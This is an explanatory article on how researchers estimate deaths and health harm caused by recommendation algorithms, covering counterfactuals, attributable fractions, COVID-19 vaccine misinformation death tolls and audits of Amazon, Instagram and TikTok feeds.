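# Estimating deaths and health harm caused by algorithmic recommendation systems

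## What it means to attribute a death to a recommendation system

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. These systems build the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X, and recommend products on Amazon and films on Netflix. Critics have blamed them for deaths from vaccine refusal, suicide and mob violence. Researchers in epidemiology, psychology, economics and computer science have tried to estimate that harm, using methods that measure very different things.

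Rogers argued in *Facebook as a Life-Critical System* that legal liability would make the platforms "stop killing us", and published estimates of deaths run into the thousands. The Council of Canadian Academies, for example, attributed 2,800 Canadian deaths in 2021 to vaccine refusal among people who thought COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. That figure covers the effect of the belief, whatever its source. Some of those people picked it up from relatives or television and others from social media posts, only some of which reached them because software had moved the posts up a feed. Estimating how many of the 2,800 deaths the software caused requires estimating how many of those people would have died without it.

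Attributable deaths are the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred in a stated alternative, called the counterfactual. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) defines causation in the same way, as the difference between a world with the supposed cause and an otherwise identical world without it. Under this definition, an event can have several causes. A lit match and oxygen both cause a fire, since neither would have done it alone. Likewise, a false claim about a vaccine and a reader's existing distrust of science can both cause the reader to refuse it. So a death can be attributable to a ranking even if the ranking did not cause it alone.

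### How software ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented case, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished feed back to its inputs. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from other accounts, which it finds through models of the user's interests. Filters drop posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining candidate, the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. A weighted sum of those probabilities gives the score:

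score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The system then applies some multipliers to the score. With the default settings in the published code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, of its score. The system then assembles the feed from the ranked posts and adds advertisements. X (2026) describes the same sum in the notes to a newer release, from May. In that release, a model built on the design of the Grok language model makes the predictions, and a predicted block, mute or report lowers a post's score.

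Every action in that sum is something a user does on a screen, and none measures whether a post is true or what happens to the reader afterward. Outsiders also cannot tell which actions the system rewards most, because the released code sets all 30 weights to zero by default and X does not disclose the values it uses. Anyone who wants to know how the ranking affects people therefore has to measure it from outside or get the company's cooperation.

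In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes YouTube as ranking by expected watch time and Facebook by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, but he considers platforms much more alike than different. He also points out that the system learns from what users do, while users and creators adapt to what it rewards, which complicates blame. When YouTube viewers end up watching extreme videos, both the algorithm and their own choices were necessary, though people argue over which is responsible.

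### From a ranking to a death

In the usual account, a ranking lifts a post, and a user sees it, comes to believe it, acts on the belief (by declining a vaccine, say), falls ill and dies. In a suicide, a change of mood may take the place of the belief. Only some people go on from each step to the next. Suppose that a ranking shows a post to an extra million people, that one in twenty of them comes to believe it, that one in ten of the believers skips a vaccine as a result, and that skipping it adds one in a thousand to the risk of death. The extra million viewers then lead to five deaths. These rates are invented, but claims about deaths often appear alongside view counts in the millions, and rarely with the calculation that connects the two.

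The losses begin with exposure, when the system shows someone an item. Some of the people who saw a post at the top of a feed would have scrolled down to it anyway or heard the same claim elsewhere. Users also engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

Psychologists study what happens between seeing a claim and acting on it. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) report that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes, and small effects on average on stated intentions. There is little evidence about its effects on behavior because few studies measure them.

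Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, put the average correlation between belief and behavior at 0.17, which means that belief accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in behavior. Beliefs about consequences, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", correlate with behavior at 0.30 on average, while beliefs that something exists, which include most conspiracy theories, correlate at only 0.12. Lee and Albarracín explain the difference by the number of inferences a person has to make. Someone who thinks drug companies fabricated the pandemic must still conclude that the disease is not dangerous, and then that the vaccine is unnecessary, before the belief affects whether they get vaccinated. If they are right, a tally of misinformation that gives equal weight to a side-effect rumor and a conspiracy theory about drug companies will misjudge their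 effects on behavior.

None of this shows that the harm is negligible. Three percent of the variation in behavior does not mean 3 percent of deaths, and a small average shift across hundreds of millions of users can kill many people. A post can also affect some people much more than the average. Van der Linden and colleagues note that people judge repeated claims to be truer, with the largest gains in the first few exposures, so a study that shows people a claim once may understate the effect of a feed over a month. But a correlation between belief and behavior can overstate the influence of belief, because people also adopt beliefs that fit what they already do.

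### Four effects and their counterfactuals

Statisticians call the exact effect that a study tries to estimate its estimand. "Deaths caused by social media" can refer to at least four estimands, and each requires comparison with a different hypothetical world.

| Effect | The world to compare with |
|---|---|
| The platform exists | The same people without the platform, spending the time on other media and other company |
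| A type of content is on the platform | The same platform and ranking, without those posts |
| The platform uses its present ranking | The same users and posts, in a different stated order |
| The company makes one design change | The same system with that one change undone |

A platform and its ranking system can have opposite effects on deaths. The platform might prevent deaths overall by carrying health advice, even if its ranking causes more deaths than another ranking of the same posts would. Epidemiologists faced this problem of choosing a comparison well before social media. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) points out that the number of deaths due to obesity depends on how we imagine obesity being eliminated, since changed eating habits would affect mortality very differently from widespread liposuction.

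The effect of a platform existing is broader than the effect of its ranking. Someone who quits Facebook loses the ranking, but also the friends, the groups and the resharing button, so a study of people who leave a platform cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. Because nobody can vary a real site's structure and its ranking separately, *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulated four structures, modeled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and ran each with a newest-first and a most-popular-first ranking.

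The effect of a type of content can mean two things. A post is vaccine-skeptical if it implies vaccines are harmful, whether or not it is false. On a real feed, such a post may also have a frightening tone or a presenter the viewer likes. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) distinguishes the effect of content as the algorithm delivers it, including these other features, from the effect of changing one feature while everything else stays fixed. A company deciding whether to show less of the content needs to know the combined effect. A laboratory test of a bare claim comes closer to measuring the effect of the single feature.

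Researchers use "algorithmic amplification" to mean the extra exposure that a ranking gives to some content compared with a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), for instance, defines "algorithmic lift" as the rate at which a type of content appears in the recommended feed minus its rate in the chronological one. But a chronological feed also affects what users see. It favors accounts that post often, and posts still go viral in it wherever users can reshare. An amplification figure is close to meaningless without its baseline, because the same ranking might look harmless compared with a chronological feed and lethal compared with one that favored public health agencies.

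A single design change can have an effect out of proportion to its size. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a campaign on a video platform changed at most one in roughly 400 of the videos a user received each day. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 percent and use at night by nearly 15 percent. Earlier experiments that switched Facebook off, or replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, cut use or engagement by something like 20 to 50 percent. The comparison across platforms is rough, but changing a quarter of a percent of the feed clearly had more than a quarter of a percent of the effect of removing or reordering all of it. Researchers therefore cannot divide the effect of a whole platform among its features.

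### Viewers differ from other people

After choosing a counterfactual, researchers usually try to estimate an average treatment effect, which is the mean change in an outcome that an exposure causes across a population. Random assignment makes this simple because chance decides who sees the content. Without it, researchers have to compare people who saw the content with people who did not, and those groups already differed before the exposure.

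Confounding occurs when an exposure and an outcome are linked because something else causes both. Someone who distrusts doctors may watch more vaccine-skeptical videos and also refuse more vaccines, so the two would be correlated even if the videos persuaded nobody. A common form is self-selection, in which people seek out what they already believe. Tay and colleagues observe that a hesitant person who searches for information about vaccines will meet more misinformation than someone who comes across it by chance.

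On a personalized feed, the software also helps select who sees what. Athey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot. Students with homework questions get answers full of facts, and they use the chatbot more than people who ask about relationships. Facts and heavy use are therefore correlated in the records, but adding facts to the relationship advice might not make people use the chatbot more. Similarly, a platform's logs could show that people who see more vaccine-injury stories are more likely to refuse vaccination, even if the stories did not cause the refusals.

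Comparing people who held the same attitudes at the start of a study helps separate the effect of recommendations from that of existing attitudes, but it can overcorrect. Distrust makes people receptive to misinformation, and misinformation deepens distrust, so earlier recommendations may already have shaped the attitudes recorded at the start. If so, adjusting for those attitudes removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

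### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists turn an effect on risk into a share of deaths with the population attributable fraction. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, define it as the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if the risk factor had been absent. The most common formula comes from Morton Levin, who devised it for smoking and lung cancer:

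PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the causal risk ratio, which is the risk of death if everyone were exposed divided by the risk if no one were. If the risk without exposure is set to 1, exposure adds an excess of p(RR − 1), making the total risk 1 + p(RR − 1). The fraction is the excess divided by the total.

In a hypothetical country, 10,000 people die from a disease in a year. Twenty percent of the population saw one kind of content in their feeds, and seeing it raises the risk of dying from the disease by 10% (a relative risk, or RR, of 1.1). Averaged over the whole population, the exposure raises the risk by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 relative to no exposure. The fraction of deaths attributable to the exposure is 0.02 / 1.02 = 0.0196, which is about 196 of the 10,000 deaths. If removing the ranking would end all of that exposure, those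 deaths are also attributable to the ranking.

If half of those viewers would have seen the content anyway, because they follow the accounts that post it, removing the recommendations would lower exposure from 20 percent to 10 percent instead of to zero. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives the formula for this case. The relative risk across the population is 1.02 with 20 percent exposed and 1.01 with 10 percent exposed, so the fraction of deaths attributable to the ranking is (1.02 − 1.01) / 1.02 = 0.0098, or about 98 deaths. The content is as dangerous as before, but the estimate is half as large because it now counts only the deaths from exposure that the ranking added.

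Hardly anyone tries to observe such deaths directly, because it would take a very large experiment and the individual victims still couldn't be identified. With the same numbers and a country of 10 million people, the average treatment effect is about 10 extra deaths per 100,000 viewers. To detect that reliably, an experiment would need around 1.7 million people in each of its two groups (by the standard calculation, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level). About 2,157 of the people who died would have seen the content, and 196 of those deaths, or one in eleven, would be excess deaths, but nobody could tell which ones.

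The figure of 196 is also correct only if there is no confounding. Suppose viewers die at 1.5 times the rate of non-viewers, but the content raises their risk by only 10% and the rest of the difference comes from self-selection. A researcher who puts 1.5 into the formula gets 909 deaths. Even a researcher who knew the causal ratio and used 1.1 would get 196, when the correct answer is 248, because a 10% increase causes more deaths among people who were already at higher risk. Ferguson and colleagues show that Levin's formula has this flaw in general, and recommend a version that uses the share of the dead who were exposed instead of the share of the population who were exposed.

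Even a correctly calculated attributable fraction is easy to misread. Levine notes that the fractions for different causes usually add up to more than 100 percent, since removing any one of several necessary causes would have prevented the same death. The same death could be attributed in full to ranking, to distrust and to the distance to a clinic. A broad definition of exposure, such as "used social media in the past year", can also inflate the fraction. Levine remarks that one could attribute 100 percent of breast cancer to age by counting everyone over 15 as exposed to that risk factor.

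### When one person's feed changes another person's risk

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that what one person sees affects only that person. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this the assumption of no interference and notes that it usually fails for infectious disease. Someone who refuses a vaccine after watching a video may infect a neighbor who has never opened the app. If the neighbor dies, that death belongs in the toll, but a comparison of viewers with non-viewers counts it among the non-viewers, which makes the content look safer.

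Vaccine researchers separate the effect of a person's own vaccination from the effect of other people's. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) builds on a scheme with three effects. The direct effect compares a vaccinated with an unvaccinated person in the same community. The indirect effect compares two people of the same vaccination status in communities with different vaccination rates, and the overall effect compares the average risk in those communities. Many studies of COVID-19 deaths estimated only the direct effect and described it as a lower bound on the overall effect. Jia and colleagues tested that reasoning in an epidemic model and found that it can fail, for example when the virus becomes more transmissible or more deadly over time. This can happen if vaccination postpones some infections into the worse period. A count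 of deaths only among people who saw the recommended content is therefore not necessarily a conservative estimate of the total.

Interference also occurs within the platforms themselves, because users reshare what they see and creators make more of what does well. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) shows that when a company tests a new ranking on a small share of its users, creators have not yet adapted to it, and most of the test users' friends are still passing on what the old ranking showed them. The result can differ systematically from the effect of switching everybody. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed and finds no change in their views does not show what would happen if the whole country switched.

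## Death tolls worked out from what people believed

Researchers calculate the most widely quoted death tolls from what people believed rather than from what their feeds showed them. They estimate how many people refused a COVID-19 vaccine because of a false belief, model how many deaths would have occurred if those people had been vaccinated, and subtract that number from the actual deaths.

During 2021, health agencies published death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Modelers could then subtract one from the other, a fairly routine step, to work out roughly how many lives an extra million vaccinations would save. But no agency counted the people who refused vaccination because of a false belief, so each study had to get that number some other way.

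### The Johns Hopkins range

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated in 2021 that voluntary non-vaccination was costing the United States at least $1 billion a day, according to *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information*, a summary in the epidemiology newsletter Epi Monitor. The center simply assumed that misinformation and disinformation caused 5 to 30 percent of this harm, which gives $50 million to $300 million a day from May 2021 onward.

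The center also estimated that 2 to 12 million people were unvaccinated because of such information. Those figures are exactly 5 and 30 percent of 40 million, so the center seems to have applied the same assumption to people instead of dollars. It did not estimate deaths.

The sixfold range fairly reflects how little anyone knew, but people who cite the result tend to leave out the assumption. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, a 2025 paper, puts the estimated daily cost of COVID-19 misinformation "during the pandemic" at $50 million to $300 million. The original figure covered only refused vaccines, and only from May 2021.

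### The Canadian simulation

The estimate of 2,800 Canadian deaths comes from *Fault Lines* (2023), a report by a 13-member expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies. The panel commissioned an agent-based model, which simulates individual people ("agents") during the epidemic. The model had a million agents, with results scaled up to the Canadian population aged 12 and over, and ran in weekly steps from March 1 to November 30, 2021. Each week, every agent had a chance of catching COVID-19, and then of going to hospital or dying, that depended on vaccination status. The modelers first adjusted the simulation to match what had happened, including about 7,900 deaths.

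The data on beliefs came from an August 2021 survey by the polling firm Abacus Data. It classed 7 percent of adults as reluctant to get the vaccine and another 7 percent as refusing it, or about 2.1 million people in each group. In the reluctant group, 34 percent agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, as did 73 percent of the refusers. Together, these shares represent about 2.2 million people, close to the 2.35 million extra vaccinations in the model. Even more of each group, 66 and 85 percent respectively, agreed that vaccines cause many problems that are covered up.

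The panel then ran three alternative histories. In the first two, everyone who held the belief in question became willing to be vaccinated.

| Scenario | Extra people vaccinated | Deaths avoided | Share of the 7,900 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | 2,350,000 | 2,800 | 35% |
| Nobody thinks vaccine harms are covered up | 3,233,000 | 2,900 | 37% |
| Everyone accepts vaccination | 4,328,000 | 3,000 | 38% |

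In the third scenario, almost 2 million more people are vaccinated than in the first, but only about 200 more lives are saved. The panel attributes much of the benefit to timing, because in all three scenarios the oldest people got their doses earlier, before the autumn wave.

But the earlier timing was only partly due to belief. In the scenarios, willing people filled vaccination slots that had gone unused in the spring, and the panel acknowledges that logistics explain some of the unused doses. The three scenarios are identical up to mid-July because all of them still had willing people waiting. So the 2,800 figure combines the effect of removing a belief with the effect of a faster rollout. A cleaner test would have modeled the faster rollout with beliefs unchanged, then counted only the additional deaths avoided by removing the belief.

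The two beliefs also overlap. If 73 percent of refusers held one and 85 percent held the other, at least 58 percent held both, so at least roughly four in five of the refusers who thought the disease was a hoax also thought that vaccine harms were being covered up. In the first scenario, these people stop believing in the hoax and get vaccinated even though they still believe in the cover-up. The two tolls add up to 5,700 deaths, but vaccinating everybody would have prevented only 3,000. This is an example of Levine's point about attributable fractions, and it means that the tolls for different false beliefs should not be added together.

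The Canadian and Johns Hopkins figures also differ much more than they appear to. The Johns Hopkins center assumed that misinformation accounted for at most 30 percent of the harm from voluntary non-vaccination. In the Canadian model, one belief accounts for 54 percent of the missing vaccinations and 93 percent of the preventable deaths.

### The American simulation

The US figure of 45,000 deaths comes from Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*. They used a microsimulation, which also follows simulated individuals, and compared a baseline with scenarios without the misinformation. For 2021 they estimated that misinformation contributed to:

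- 45,000 avertable deaths (range 40,800 to 50,000)
- 66,000 hospitalizations (59,300 to 72,500)
- nearly 2.3 million cases (2.04 to 2.5 million)
- $2 billion in hospital costs ($1.79 to $2.33 billion).

An earlier conference abstract of the study, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, describes the inputs as the prevalence of vaccine misinformation and vaccine hesitancy in each state and age group. This improves on the Canadian model, which applied one national figure for belief to every province and age. Three of the US study's four authors, Colleen Higgins, Hui-Han Chen and Sachiko Ozawa, also built the Canadian model, so the American result is better seen as a second use of the method than as an independent check on it.

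The range around the 45,000 is also narrow, at about 10 percent either side. If half of the people counted as misinformed would have refused the vaccine anyway, the toll would be closer to 22,500, far below the bottom of the range. In its uncertainty analysis, the Canadian panel varied infection rates, vaccination rates and costs by 10 percent, but it also kept the assumption that everyone who believed the misinformation would otherwise have accepted the vaccine.

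### The 319,000 preventable deaths

A much larger number often comes up in the same discussions. *Estimating Vaccine-Preventable COVID-19 Deaths Among Adults Under Counterfactual Vaccination Scenarios* (Zhong, Glazer and colleagues, 2023) estimated that full vaccination of US adults could have prevented 318,979 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022, about half of the 641,305 reported. The team came from Microsoft, Brown, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. Michigan Public (2022) reported the result in May, sixteen months before the journal published it.

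For each state, Zhong and colleagues found the week in which vaccination peaked and assumed the state had kept up that pace until every adult had two doses. They applied each week's actual death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people to the new proportions of each, and subtracted the resulting deaths from the reported ones. The share of deaths that were preventable ranged from 25 percent in Massachusetts to 74 percent in Alaska. The national figure also depends heavily on the vaccination target, and falls to 177,998 if 85 percent of adults are vaccinated instead of all of them.

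This calculation does not include misinformation as a factor. The 319,000 deaths include those of people who refused vaccination because of a false claim, people who thought they were too young to worry, and people who never got around to it. They also include the deaths of some people who were vaccinated, but later than they would have been at the peak pace.

News coverage soon linked the figure to misinformation anyway. NPR's *How vaccine misinformation made the COVID-19 death toll worse* (2022) discussed preventable deaths under a headline about misinformation. *Rising vaccine hesitancy and misinformation fuel preventable COVID deaths* (2023), a short web summary of an article in The Conversation, attributed all 319,000 deaths to "health myths" and cited the Johns Hopkins figure of $50 million to $300 million a day in the same sentence. The death figure includes no estimate of the effect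 of misinformation, and the Johns Hopkins figure relies on an assumed share due to misinformation.

The fact-checking site Science Feedback reports a similar estimate by the Peterson Center on Healthcare and the Kaiser Family Foundation, that full adult vaccination could have prevented 234,000 deaths. *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (2023) gives another such estimate and correctly attributes the deaths to non-vaccination in its title. The 45,000 deaths that Higgins and colleagues attribute to misinformation are about a seventh of the 319,000, although the two figures cover different periods.

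### Whether the belief causes the refusal

The Canadian and US death tolls depend on whether these beliefs caused people to refuse vaccines. Someone who has already decided against a vaccine, perhaps because they dislike the government or their friends are refusing, may tell a pollster that the disease is exaggerated to make the decision sound reasonable. In that case, correcting the belief would not change the decision.

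The timing of the Canadian survey makes this a real worry. Many provinces had opened first doses to all adults between mid-April and mid-May 2021, and Abacus ran its survey in August, so most of the refusers had had months to turn down a dose before anyone asked what they believed. Refusers also trusted doctors less than other people did, and the reluctant group tended to avoid vaccines in general. Either the distrust or the general avoidance could produce both the belief and the refusal. *Fault Lines* states in its technical appendix that the panel assumed the causal link based on earlier research and that the model does not establish it.

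Surveys by the COVID States Project, a group of US university researchers, give some idea of how much the assumption matters. They asked people about four false claims concerning the vaccines. Of those who correctly rejected all four, 5 percent were resistant to vaccination, compared with 25 percent of those who believed none but were unsure about at least one. Among people who believed at least one claim, 39 percent were resistant, but 44 percent had been vaccinated.

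Of every 100 believers, 39 are resistant, and the rule in the Canadian model would attribute all 39 to the belief. If the belief disappeared and they behaved like the people who rejected every claim, 5 would still be resistant, so the belief would account for 34. If they behaved like the people who were unsure, 25 would still be resistant, so it would account for 14. Even 14 may be too many, since the groups differed in other ways.

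The COVID States researchers adjusted for some of those differences, including politics, trust in institutions and news consumption, and false beliefs still predicted attitudes to the vaccine. This makes distrust and partisanship less likely explanations for the link. But it doesn't show whether the false beliefs came before the refusal, because the same correlation would appear if people refused the vaccine first and then looked for reasons.

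Another COVID States Project report found that a third of the people who believed a false claim knew that scientific and medical experts rejected it. Their belief can hardly be a simple gap in knowledge, and may have more to do with whom they trust. The report also found that people of high socioeconomic status were among the most likely to hold false beliefs early in the pandemic, and that graduates and high earners later moved sharply toward rejecting them. They may have changed their minds before getting vaccinated, or they may have got vaccinated for work or travel and then had less need to believe the claims.

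The strongest evidence that false claims can cause vaccine refusal comes from experiments. Van der Linden and colleagues describe one in which people who read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory said they were less likely to immunize a fictitious child against a new disease. They had no earlier decision about that disease to justify, so the claim itself must have shifted their intentions. But the average effects in such experiments are small, and none comes close to showing that every believer would otherwise have been vaccinated.

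In individual cases, the link between a belief and a death is sometimes convincing. *Protecting vaccine confidence* (Tavares, 2026) describes a four-year-old girl who died of diphtheria in Palermo in August 2026. Her parents had reportedly left all four of their children unvaccinated because they believed that a vaccine had caused autism in a close relative. It seems unlikely that they made up this belief afterward as an excuse. But an emergency department had first diagnosed tonsillitis and sent the girl home, and investigators are examining her medical care as well as her vaccination history. The reported facts also don't show whether the parents got the idea from relatives, the internet or both.

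In a 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF, parents who skipped or delayed their children's vaccines were more often uncertain about vaccine myths than consistently convinced of them, according to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large 'malleable middle' on vaccine misinformation*. A death toll that counts only people who believe false claims leaves out the uncertain parents, even if false claims made them unsure. It can also include believers who would have refused vaccines anyway.

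### The case that the figures are conservative

The Canadian panel calls its estimates conservative, and some of its reasons are good. Official counts probably missed some COVID-19 deaths. The model also kept an unvaccinated person's weekly risk of infection the same in every scenario, although more vaccination would have reduced the spread of the virus and lowered everyone's risk. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for the 319,000 figure. The panel doesn't mention that people who think a disease is a hoax are probably also less careful about masks and distancing, and its toll leaves out any deaths caused that way.

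Several of the panel's other reasons concern money. The $300 million in hospital costs is an underestimate because it leaves out physicians' fees, lost wages and the treatment of long COVID, but these omissions don't affect the number of deaths.

These arguments all concern what happens after a person refuses the vaccine. They don't show that the belief caused the refusal, and if some believers would have refused anyway, the toll is too high. If only half of the believers would otherwise have been vaccinated, the toll would be halved, and the infections and deaths that the model leaves out would have to double what remains to reach the published number. Jia and colleagues' finding that ignoring transmission does not always produce an underestimate is another reason for caution. It is fair to call the Canadian toll "conservative" only if one accepts that the believers would have been vaccinated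 without the belief.

### No recommendation system in the models

None of these calculations includes a recommendation system. The Johns Hopkins center assumed a share for all misinformation, whatever its source. Zhong and colleagues used counts of deaths and doses. Higgins and colleagues started from how common misinformation and hesitancy were and did not examine how either had spread.

The Canadian panel published a full list of its inputs, and none of them measures the effect of recommendation algorithms. The list covers cases, hospitalizations, deaths, vaccination coverage, willingness to vaccinate, population, life expectancy, hospital costs and "Vaccine Hesitancy Attributable to Misinformation". The source given for the last entry is an article in the magazine *Maclean's* that reported the Abacus poll. The poll figures used in the model record whether people agreed with a statement,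 but not where they had heard it. *Fault Lines* discusses recommendation algorithms elsewhere as one of the things that spread misinformation, but the panel did not use that discussion in its estimate of 2,800 deaths.

The model would therefore give the same estimate of 2,800 deaths whether all of the believers got the idea from a ranked feed or none of them did. Because a survey of beliefs doesn't show where people got them, other researchers have started with measured exposure to the content instead.

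## Audits of what recommendation systems show people

An audit is an outside test of what a platform shows people, unlike a survey, which records what they believe. Researchers have three main ways to run an audit. They can set up test accounts, often automated, that imitate users. They can collect records from real users who agree to share them. Or they can combine the two, using automated accounts that replay a real person's viewing history and then follow only the recommendations.

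### Test accounts on Amazon

Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, used automated browsers to study Amazon. They chose 48 search queries on ten vaccine topics. For each query and each of five ways of sorting the results, a program opened Amazon in a browser window with no history, ran the search, saved the top ten results and erased its cookies. Repeating this daily for 15 days in May 2020 produced 36,000 search results (48 queries × 5 sort orders × 10 results × 15 days). The researchers labeled the products and found that 10.47 percent of the results promoted health misinformation, 8.99 percent debunked it, and the rest did neither.

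To study personalization, the researchers ran 40 accounts for a week that August. Thirty-six of them built up a history by repeating one action, such as clicking on a book or adding it to the cart, on material that promoted misinformation, debunked it or was neutral. Two control accounts ran the same searches without building a history, and two twin accounts copied the controls. Any difference between a control and its twin had to be noise, so the researchers counted only larger differences as personalization.

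Accounts that interacted with misinformation were recommended more of it than the other accounts were. Clicking on a misleading book led to more misinformation on the homepage than adding the same book to the cart did.

The 36,000 results include many repeats, because the two experiments together found only 4,997 different products. The 10.47 percent figure depends both on what sellers list and on how Amazon orders it. Comparing sort orders helps separate these two effects. For the same queries, Amazon's default order, "featured", returned a lot of vaccine misinformation, while sorting by newest arrivals returned more books and products that debunked it.

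### The ratio, the lift and the baseline

Suppose vaccine-skeptical posts make up 3 percent of a ranked feed and 2 percent of a chronological feed for the same users. The amplification ratio is 3 / 2 = 1.5, and the additive lift is 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. The ratio can be large even when the change is tiny. If the share rises from 0.01 to 0.03 percent, the ratio is 3, but the lift is only two posts in every 10,000. The lift is more useful for estimating deaths, because only the extra exposure can cause extra harm.

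Both measures change with the baseline. Here is the same ranked feed, with its 3 percent of vaccine-skeptical posts, compared with three invented alternatives:

| Alternative feed | Vaccine-skeptical share | Ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 2% | 1.5 | +1 point |
| Most popular posts first | 4% | 0.75 | −1 point |
| Health agencies favored | 0.5% | 6 | +2.5 points |

The ranking amplifies the content by the first and last comparisons and suppresses it by the middle one.

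Shares also leave out how long people scroll. Suppose vaccine-skeptical posts make up 3% of the ranked feed and 2% of the chronological feed. If someone scrolls through 200 posts a day in the ranked feed but only 100 in the chronological feed, they see six vaccine-skeptical posts instead of two. That is three times as many posts, although the share is only 1.5 times as large. Experiments that removed Facebook's ranking cut engagement considerably, so the extra scrolling could account for a large part of the effect. Test accounts that scroll for a fixed time or a fixed number of posts don't measure it at all.

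### Vaccine misinformation on Instagram

Some audits have no baseline. For *Malgorithm* (2021), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, had volunteers open new Instagram profiles and follow set lists of accounts. Some lists contained health authorities and others prominent opponents of vaccination. The volunteers liked posts at random because Instagram's newest recommendation feature did not work for inactive accounts. They took a screenshot when Instagram recommended misinformation.

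Over 64 days in the autumn of 2020, they recorded 104 such posts. More than half were about COVID-19 and a fifth were about vaccines. Profiles that followed only health authorities got none, but those that also followed conspiracy accounts got some.

The volunteers saved only the misinformation, so the total number of recommendations is unknown. About one in ten posts was misinformation if Instagram showed them 1,000, and about one in 500 if it showed them 50,000. The test proves that Instagram recommended false health claims to accounts that followed people who made them, but it can't be used to calculate a ratio or a lift.

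Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that the research was five months out of date and covered just 104 posts. The missing total is a bigger problem than the small number, since a few posts are enough to show that the company's filters let some misinformation through. The Center made a much stronger claim, calling the algorithm an "imminent critical threat to lives", but its test did not measure whether anybody believed the posts or refused a vaccine because of them.

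### Teenage test accounts

Several groups have tested how quickly a teenager's account fills up with videos about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) describes eight TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, two in each of four English-speaking countries. One account in each pair had an ordinary female username, and the other's contained "loseweight". The researchers watched every video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked it. They skipped all other videos immediately, and recorded the first 30 minutes.

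TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within eight minutes. The Center classed videos explicitly about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide as harmful. According to the Daily Dot, these appeared every 206 seconds on the ordinary accounts and every 66 seconds on the "loseweight" accounts. In half an hour, the "loseweight" accounts would therefore see about 27 harmful videos and the ordinary accounts about 9, which is three times as many, or 18 more. The "loseweight" accounts were shown 12 times as many videos about suicide and self-harm as the ordinary accounts.

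Both groups of accounts had TikTok's ranked feed, so these ratios measure how that feed responds to a username, and then to the extra likes an account gives once it receives more of the videos. They do not measure what a different ranking would have shown. With four accounts in each group and no identical accounts to measure random variation, chance could also explain part of the difference.

The rates per minute depend partly on how fast the researchers skipped videos. Someone who watches cooking videos to the end gets through far fewer videos in half an hour, and so sees fewer harmful ones. The categories were also broad. By the Center's published rates, about 450 of the 595 videos it logged were about mental health or body image in general, which included weight-loss videos with healthy advice. Even the harmful category included videos about recovery, because the researchers could not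 reliably judge a video's intent. The Center argues that such videos may still distress people. They may also help some people, so a feed with more of these videos is not always more dangerous.

Amnesty International ran longer tests on TikTok with two research groups. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to automated accounts with an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times as many as on accounts without the interest, which implies a difference of about 45 percentage points. Amnesty International's *France* (2025) describes a follow-up with French teenage accounts. Within three to four hours, the accounts that engaged with mental health content were getting videos that romanticized suicide.

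The Center for Countering Digital Hate has since replaced "Hate" with "Harm" in its name. Its newest test, *The Looks Trap*, used TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page, gives the main results:

- One account got harmful "looksmaxxing" videos, about extreme ways to improve one's appearance, within eight minutes.
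- Another got suicide and self-harm content within five minutes.
- By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules.
- After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about their bodies, the accounts got 19 times as many recommendations of suicide and self-harm content.

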